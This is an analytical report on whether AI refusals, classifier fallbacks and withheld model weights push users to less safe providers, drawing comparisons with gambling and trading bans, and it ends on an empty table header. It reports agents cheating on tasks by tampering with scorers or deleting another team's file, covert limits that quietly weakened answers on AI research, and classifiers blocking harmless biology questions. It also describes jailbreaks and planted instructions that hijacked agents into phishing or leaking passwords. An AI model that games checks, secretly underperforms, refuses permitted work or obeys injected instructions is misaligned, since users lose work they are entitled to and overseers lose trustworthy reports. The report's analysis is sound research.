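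Users have more reason to try another provider after a refusal than after an answer from a weaker model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each blocked request would cause 1 unit of harm if the restricted model answered it, 2 if another provider's model did, and 0.3 if the weaker model did. If 30% of users take a refused request to the other provider, the average harm per request is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If only 10% do so when the weaker model answers, the average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.47, so the fallback does less harm even though it answers every request. But if only 20% left after a refusal, the average harm would be 0.4 and refusing would be better. Real numbers would have to come from providers' records.

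### Mythos for about 200 organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

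Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Others spent two months lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports.

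Gamblers who move offshore find much the same games with fewer protections. But if Mythos was better at hacking than any other model, criminals denied access to it could find only weaker tools elsewhere. The harm ratio for such uses would then be below 1, so displacement could not have raised total harm. Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to fix software flaws before that happened.

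### Fable 5's visible fallback

Fable 5 has classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

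Some users try to get past the classifiers with prompts known as jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours of testing under a reward scheme, outsiders found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Amazon's researchers then found the narrower bypass that led to the suspension.

When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, ordinary users regained most of the access they had lost, but the professionals with the most use for it did not. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in testing. Users can now ask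 Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Opus 5 does answer these biologists. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still listed Opus 5 as the usual fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

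### Verified users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens the limits for people who defend computer systems. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed identity checks (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. For the next generation, OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most teams and also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber.

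Anthropic had a similar programme with a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
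| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier, where the US government helps review new applicants. People without approval can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing.

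Verified access, like professional-client status in retail derivatives, depends on checks that identify the right people, and approved users can still lend their accounts or lose control of them. The caps on users and the requirement to replace API keys (the codes that give software access to the model) at least every seven days limit this risk.

An honest specialist can fail the checks. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because it can't verify what the organisation does, because a government could force the organisation to hand over access, or because the organisation's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has rejected.

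Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws. They receive a list of findings and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This removes one reason to look for another provider, though it does not help a tester whose job is to write exploits.

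### GPT-5.6's first customers

The US administration approved customers case by case for the limited first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The aim was reportedly to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

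OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. It had told customers to expect a general release within weeks. Customers who expected such a short wait had little reason to switch, so we can learn little from GPT-5.6 about what people would do if a company withheld a model indefinitely.

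### What a refusal costs a model

The best measurements of how users react to refusals come from LMArena, a free website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models each answer or refuse, and the visitor votes for the better response before learning the models' names.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as refusals due to a lack of access to live data.

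| | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because visitors can also declare a tie. Users minded ethical refusals less when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed their request. This suggests that a provider loses more goodwill by blocking harmless requests than by blocking dangerous ones.

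Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to ask what refusals do to competition between models. They estimated a discrete-choice model, a statistical method that gives each option a value and finds the values that best explain people's choices. In the simplest version, if two answers have values a and b, the first wins with probability

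eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two equally good answers each win half the time. If a refusal lowers the value of one answer by 3, that answer's chance of winning falls to about 5%. Kireyev and Vitorino's model also covers the user's earlier choice between writing a safe prompt and a risky one. This matters for displacement because a user who expects a refusal may not ask, and would then count as having stopped.

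Researchers found that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source ones, but refuse more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

To see why, suppose 90 of every 100 prompts are safe and 10 are risky, and proprietary models win 70% of the safe ones but only 30% of the risky ones because they refuse so many. Their overall share is 66%. If all models refused the same prompts, refusals would no longer put proprietary models at a disadvantage, and their share might rise to 70%. A uniform rule would leave users with fewer places to take a refused request, much as South Korea's rules on foreign leveraged funds do for investors, but it would also strengthen the largest AI companies.

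The finding that open-source models gain market share when other models refuse requests is the closest thing to direct evidence that refusals push users to other models. But those shares are modelled from votes on a test site, not from records of what people bought or used.

### Free votes and paying customers

On LMArena, choosing the other answer takes no extra effort because it is already on the screen. A paying customer who gets a refusal has to open another service, perhaps subscribe to it, and explain the task again. A company may also have to rewrite its prompts and get approval for a new supplier. LMArena visitors don't know which models they are comparing, so habit and brand loyalty can't influence their votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites evidence that most firms use a single model for the vast majority of their AI use.

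Caoui also used LMArena votes to study demand, once assuming that people pick the best model for each prompt and once assuming that they commit to one company for everything. A model might, for example, refuse two of the 100 requests a customer makes each month. If the customer chooses prompt by prompt, those two go to another provider and the other 98 stay, a loss the first provider would barely notice in its records. If the customer uses only one company, either all 100 stay or all 100 move, including the 98 that nobody had blocked.

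Votes on refusals may also exaggerate the effect of falling back to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A weaker model's answer may reduce disappointment similarly, though the study measured opinions, not whether anyone changed provider.

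### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Unlike the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks, these "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" came with no notice to users. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

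Anthropic argued that enforcing the limit this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy does have an advantage, because someone who doesn't know about a limit has no reason to take the request to another company or keep rephrasing it until it gets through.

Critics replied within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said it was appalling to be underhandedly denied the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limits would slow medical research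 that depends on AI.

The figure of 0.03%, or three requests in every 10,000, understates how many people had reason to worry. If AI development made up 1% of traffic, for example, another 97 AI development requests in every 10,000 would get full answers from Fable 5, but the people who sent them couldn't be sure of that. Once users know that hidden limits exist, they may move even unrestricted work to another provider.

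The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible, while warning that users might see more false alarms. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 now either refuses such requests or passes them to Opus 4.8 with a notice. None of the critics Goldman quotes mentions moving to another provider. Usage data would be hard to interpret because the suspension began two days later.

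### Did blocked specialists move?

There appears to be no published survey or usage data on whether security researchers or biologists changed models after a company refused them access. After Fable 5 returned in July, some users reported that it blocked basic biology questions (*Fable's Return and Fallout*), but such complaints don't show whether the users switched to another model.

Anthropic attributes its delays in reviewing Red Team applications to high demand, which suggests that many specialists would rather apply for verified access than switch providers. Approval can be quick, though. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Claude's safeguards one morning and had approval that afternoon. But this is only one case, and a successful one. The people most likely to switch are those Anthropic turned down and those who didn't want to submit an ID. Applicants can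 also use a rival's model while they wait.

A specialist who does move may not end up with a less safe provider. A tester whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, which also checks identities and monitors use. If both reject the tester, they can run an open-weight model without identity checks or monitoring.

Even with good data on specialists, researchers would not know what malicious users do. Suppose 500 sessions trigger a fallback, and five of them involve someone planning an attack. If 50 harmless users and four of the five attackers take their requests elsewhere, the displacement share is 11% overall but 80% among the attackers.

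The August change to the biology classifier could be used to measure the harmless part. If Fable 5's fallbacks had been driving people with everyday biology and health questions to other companies, some should have come back once most of those fallbacks ended. OpenRouter could check whether rivals' share of these questions fell after 7 August, compared with their share of questions on subjects that Fable 5 had never blocked. Professional biologists would need a separate test, since the August change left most of their work blocked.

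## Restrictions on model weights

A security researcher refused by every closed provider can still download a capable open-weight model if someone has published one. There are three ways to restrict the supply of these models. A developer can keep a model's weights private from the start, a developer or website can withdraw weights that are already public, and a government can bar people from using or exporting particular weights.

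Withdrawal rarely works because weights are files. People who have a copy can remove the safeguards and pass the file on, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A single re-upload makes the model public again. Suppose that each person who downloads a model has a one in 1,000 chance of re-uploading it after a ban. With 100 downloads, the chance that at least one person does so is about 10%. With 10,000 downloads, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Withdrawal can therefore remove an obscure model from circulation, but almost never a popular one.

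### Open-weight use since 2024

OpenRouter's token counts are the best public record of how far open-weight models have spread. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly traffic rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged 13% over the year to November, about the same as that of open-weight models from other countries.

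Counts from 2026 are much higher, though they don't all measure the same thing. According to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese laboratories had 52% of tokens among OpenRouter's nine largest vendors by mid-April, up from 15% a year earlier. Sacra put Chinese open models at more than half of all OpenRouter use by July, although its description of them as a "small fraction" in March is hard to reconcile with CodeSOTA's April figure. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, counted open-weight models from every country and found they had 69.1% of tokens among the models named in the data.

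In CodeSOTA's data, total traffic grew 11-fold in the year from spring 2025. Chinese laboratories' share of tokens rose from 15% to 52%, but other companies' traffic still grew more than sixfold, so the rising Chinese share doesn't mean that users abandoned closed models. Other companies' traffic might have grown faster without Chinese competition, but the token counts don't measure that effect.

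Free offers inflate some of the counts. Dataconomy reports that giveaways by developer tools such as Cline raised the token volume of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5. But the counts leave out companies like Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending data would leave them out too.

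Other companies are open about their use of Chinese models. Slashdot reports that Cursor, a coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and that the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

### Closed weights, price and quality

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated whether American laboratories caused this shift by keeping their best weights private. An aide told reporters that the committees were examining whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

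Use of Chinese models grew quickly in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private both before and during that growth, so that policy alone can't explain it. The Chinese models had improved. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models jumped when strong new ones came out and stayed higher after the first weeks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

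Llama's decline also suggests that quality matters more than openness. Meta published Llama's weights, and Llama was the leading open-weight family in 2023 and 2024, but by August 2026 it had less than 1% of routed traffic (Fortune, 2026). Most OpenRouter customers don't need the weights, since they call DeepSeek through an API as they would Claude. Published weights help them indirectly, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

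The price differences are large. In August, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, according to Fortune. Prices per token can mislead because the cheaper model may be worse or need more tokens. AISI avoided much of this problem by comparing the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

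Yet Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. At that rate, the 36-fold price difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Flash would correspond to only about 18% to 27% more use of the cheaper model. This almost certainly understates the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts customers despite the price. A better test would track the use of one model after its price changed.

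Closed weights matter more to a company like Airbnb, which wants to customise a model and choose where it runs. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that cost, customisation and performance close to that of the leading models drove adoption, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. OpenAI publishes the weights of some models, but not its best ones. On a combined benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025. A Qwen model published 11 days earlier scored 145.8, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss, scored 150.0.

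Even so, gpt-oss seems to have attracted some developers. In mid-2025, Chinese models accounted for most of the coding done with open-weight models on OpenRouter. By the fourth quarter, models from other countries accounted for more than half, and gpt-oss was among the main reasons, though their share later fell. Releasing more American weights might therefore have kept some users from choosing Chinese models. One candidate for release was Muse Spark, which Meta made available only through an API in April 2026. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the same month, although the margins of error overlap.

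Content limits may also have driven some users to open-weight models. More than half of open-weight use in 2025 was role-play and other creative dialogue, for which many people want a model with fewer filters. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Most of that share went to open-weight models from outside China, which rose from 22% to 43%. The shift is consistent with refusals driving people away, but cheap tokens also appeal to people who chat for hours, and no survey of users' reasons was possible in the study.

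Price and quality probably explain most of the shift among OpenRouter users. The lack of strong American models with downloadable weights probably also contributed to the shift among companies that modify and run models themselves. Nobody has estimated a displacement share for either group.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models designed to depict real people. It cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Journalists had repeatedly shown that people used such models to make nonconsensual pornography.

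Civitai announced that it would remove the models after a short delay. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them there.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found that the archived models were still available and that anyone could find them with a public search tool. It notes that sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them.

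The figure of 5,000 measures how many models moved, not how much people used them. There appear to be no published totals for the models Civitai removed or for downloads before and after the ban, so we don't know whether total downloads fell. Determined users lost little, but downloads may well have fallen because people who used to come across a model of a celebrity while browsing Civitai now had to know about an archive on another site. The Norwegian slot machine ban showed how much casual use can disappear when people no longer come across a product.

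The ban is unlikely to have backfired, though. The same file does about as much harm whichever site it comes from, so the harm ratio is close to 1. Even if every download had moved to Hugging Face, total harm would have stayed about the same.

### Government controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the rule had no measurable effect on use.

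The proposals of 2026 deal with Chinese weights that Americans download. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which the article says would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

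Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would do much less than that. The company was already on the Entity List, and Americans could still download its models. The list mainly restricts what people may sell or send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends the company nothing.

Congress and the administration have since favoured milder measures. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither listed any company over distillation nor imposed a general ban, and describes procurement bans and technical defences instead. In November the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites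 that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

No general ban is in force, so nobody can yet measure how users would respond to one. Displacement would be less of a worry than in the gambling cases, because a company that gave up Qwen might well pay for an American model, which the government considers safer. The harm ratio would then be below 1 by the government's standard.

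Circumvention is a bigger problem. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from. An engineer who hid a banned model this way would also hide it from the company's security staff, so use might become riskier than before the ban (k greater than 1). Even willing companies would need time to comply. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

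### How long withholding keeps a capability scarce

When a developer withholds weights, a capability stays scarce only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Researchers estimate this delay by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, combined about 110 comparisons of this kind from 17 benchmarks. Its results and the other main estimates from 2026 are:

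| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short, because developers can train their models on the published questions or very similar ones. Private benchmarks reduce this problem but can make the lag look too long, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly. Epoch AI also points out that closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models, which would make the true lag longer than these tests can show.

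The best current estimate for cybersecurity, the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview, is six to seven months. It is the most recent estimate, and it is based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests. Nearly all the estimates for AI in general fall between four and ten months.

According to the House committees, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. American developers have a reason to exaggerate, because they benefit from alarm about Chinese competitors, but the five-month gap is close to the independent estimates.

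This lag could change. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen for most of 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall lag had grown since January 2025. American limits on chips and distillation could lengthen it. Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it loses all access to computing power abroad (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

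### What half a year is worth

The argument for withholding weights is that defenders can use the delay to prepare. If, for illustration, they fixed 10% of the remaining software flaws each month, they would fix 34% in four months, 47% in six and 65% in ten. A developer that published the weights on the first day would permanently give up this head start.

The head start helps only if fixes reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who publish a fix long before they ship it may therefore help attackers.

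Advocates of open weights reply that this delay harms everyone else. AISI, though worried about the risks, acknowledges many of the benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and pay only for computing power. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. A provider can't change or withdraw a model that customers run themselves. Withholding weights may also leave businesses dependent on Chinese models, which is why the House committees want American developers to offer models that companies can download and adapt.

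The two sides disagree mainly about the newest models. Once attackers can download a Chinese model with a dangerous capability, withholding an equally capable American model gives defenders no more time and leaves companies like Airbnb without an American alternative. American developers could therefore keep their newest models closed and publish older ones once open-weight rivals had caught up. They would have to check each dangerous capability separately, because a rival that matches a model at hacking may still be well behind it in biology.

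## How much less safe the alternative providers are

The restrictions in Norway, the Netherlands, India and Australia would each have raised total harm if money lost with the alternative provider did between 1.4 and 3.6 times as much harm as money lost with the original one. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio directly for gambling or trading. The evidence for AI is more direct, because testers can give two models the same request and compare the responses.

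### Unlicensed gambling sites

A licensed gambling site in Britain or the Netherlands must check customers' ages and turn away anyone who has signed up to the national self-exclusion scheme. Dutch sites must also apply deposit limits. If a licensed British site refuses to pay out winnings, the customer can take the dispute to an independent body, and the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its licence. An offshore site may offer similar protections, but the customer has little chance of enforcing them.

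People who use unlicensed sites have far more gambling problems than other players. In the Dutch survey, more than a third of them were at high risk, compared with 9% of all online players. This difference of about four times could arise even if illegal sites were no more harmful than licensed ones, because high-risk players may be more likely to choose them. Suppose 90 of 1,000 online players are at high risk. If 35 of those 90 and 65 of the other 910 choose illegal sites, then 35% of the people on illegal sites are at high risk, even though the sites put none of them at risk. Some of this selection certainly happens, because people in Britain who have barred themselves through GamStop can gamble online only on unlicensed sites.

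Average losses have the same weakness. Dutch customers of illegal sites lose roughly nine times as much as customers of licensed ones, but many of them may have lost just as much on licensed sites before October 2024.

Researchers could use bank records to compare how quickly the same person makes successive deposits on illegal and licensed sites, because most of the repeat customers of illegal operators in the Gambling Commission's study also paid licensed ones. But people may turn to an illegal site on their worst nights, after a licensed one has stopped them. Their extra losses on those nights would be a real effect of the missing protection, but their state of mind would explain part of the difference in how they played.

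### Offshore brokers

Clients of an offshore broker may have no leverage cap, no automatic closing of positions when their account runs low and no protection against owing the broker money. The US leverage cap cut the loss rate of the most highly leveraged traders by about 40%, so these traders would lose around 1.7 times as much with an uncapped broker as with a capped one.

The break-even calculation requires a different number, because it compares the offshore broker with the licensed broker before the restriction, when the licensed broker also offered high leverage. A trader who moves abroad to keep trading at 200:1 is therefore about as badly off as before, and the harm ratio is close to 1 unless the offshore broker is worse in some other way, such as by charging wider spreads or refusing withdrawals. Similarly, Dutch players who move to avoid the deposit limits did not have those limits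 before, so only the other missing protections count.

No study appears to have followed traders to offshore brokers and measured their losses there.

### Chinese models in government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak to make openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running leading US models. In the simulated test environment, some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords.

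CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The department wants American models to win customers, which could bias CAISI's results, though later ones were less one-sided.

In July 2026 the agency tested GLM-5.2, the model that had grown so quickly during the Fable 5 suspension. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several kinds of harm:

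| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks of building a working exploit, with no stated malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with 31 publicly known attacks | Never hijacked |
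| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed US models |

A company worried about hijacked agents would lose much less security by moving to GLM-5.2 than by moving to the DeepSeek model of a year earlier. Someone who wants help with an exploit only has to leave the malicious purpose out of the request.

Political bias depends on the model and the language of the question. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

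For these tests, CAISI downloaded the models' weights and ran them on its own servers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports for DeepSeek. Most OpenRouter customers instead use a hosted version, and a host can add its own filters, so the models may be safer for them than the results suggest.

### Willing but less capable

A model that never refuses may still be of limited use to an attacker. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an exploit it can build. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38% and Mythos Preview earned 57%. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the classifiers and other outer safeguards that their public or partner versions might have.

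Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2 and complies just as readily with requests for offensive cyber work. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5 (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

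How to use these scores depends on the restriction. When a provider refuses a request or withholds a model from the public, it blocks help that the model would have given without safeguards, so the fair comparison is between the two models' raw abilities. Going by the number of steps, the harm ratio for someone who turns to Kimi K3 is about 0.6, and probably lower because the later steps are harder. As with Mythos, displacement cannot raise total harm until other models catch up, and CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones.

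When a whole country loses access to a model, by contrast, its users lose a version with the safeguards switched on. Suppose that they lose Opus 4.8 and move to GLM-5.2, and that harm is proportional to the ExploitBench score. If Opus's safeguards stop a fraction b of harmful attempts, the harm ratio is

21 / (38 × (1 − b)).

The ratio exceeds 1 once the safeguards stop more than about 45% of attempts, and it is about 5.5 when they stop 90%. For the same two models, it can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how well one company's safeguards work.

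### Agents that cheat

Safety also includes what an agent does when its user has asked for nothing harmful. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

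| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

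The two worst models are closed and American. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones, but their developers include the American company Nvidia as well as Z.ai and Moonshot. A Grok customer who switched to any of the four open-weight models would have an agent that cheats less.

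Cheating rates can differ more between models from the same company than between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. For a customer who lost access to Fable 5.2, staying with Anthropic and using Opus 5 would more than triple the cheating rate, while leaving for GPT-6.2 Astra would cut it by four-fifths.

The estimates are rough because there were so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best open-weight model's score of 16.6% could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 14 times as high, even before counting the uncertainty in the open-weight score.

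The order changes when Gray Swan tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. Google's newest models are among the most resistant, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. No leading model is immune. In an earlier contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

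Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Four consumer chatbots

Most people use AI through a consumer app, and the app can behave quite differently from the API. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study at McGill University in Canada, tested four chatbots, three of them through both the app and the API. One AI model played a determined user who began with an innocent topic and worked towards a harmful request in up to 20 turns. The requests covered six categories from a Canadian online safety bill, including self-harm by children, incitement to violence and sexual deepfakes. A second model judged whether the chatbot had complied in full. Each percentage below comes from 60 conversations in English and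 French.

| | API | Consumer app |
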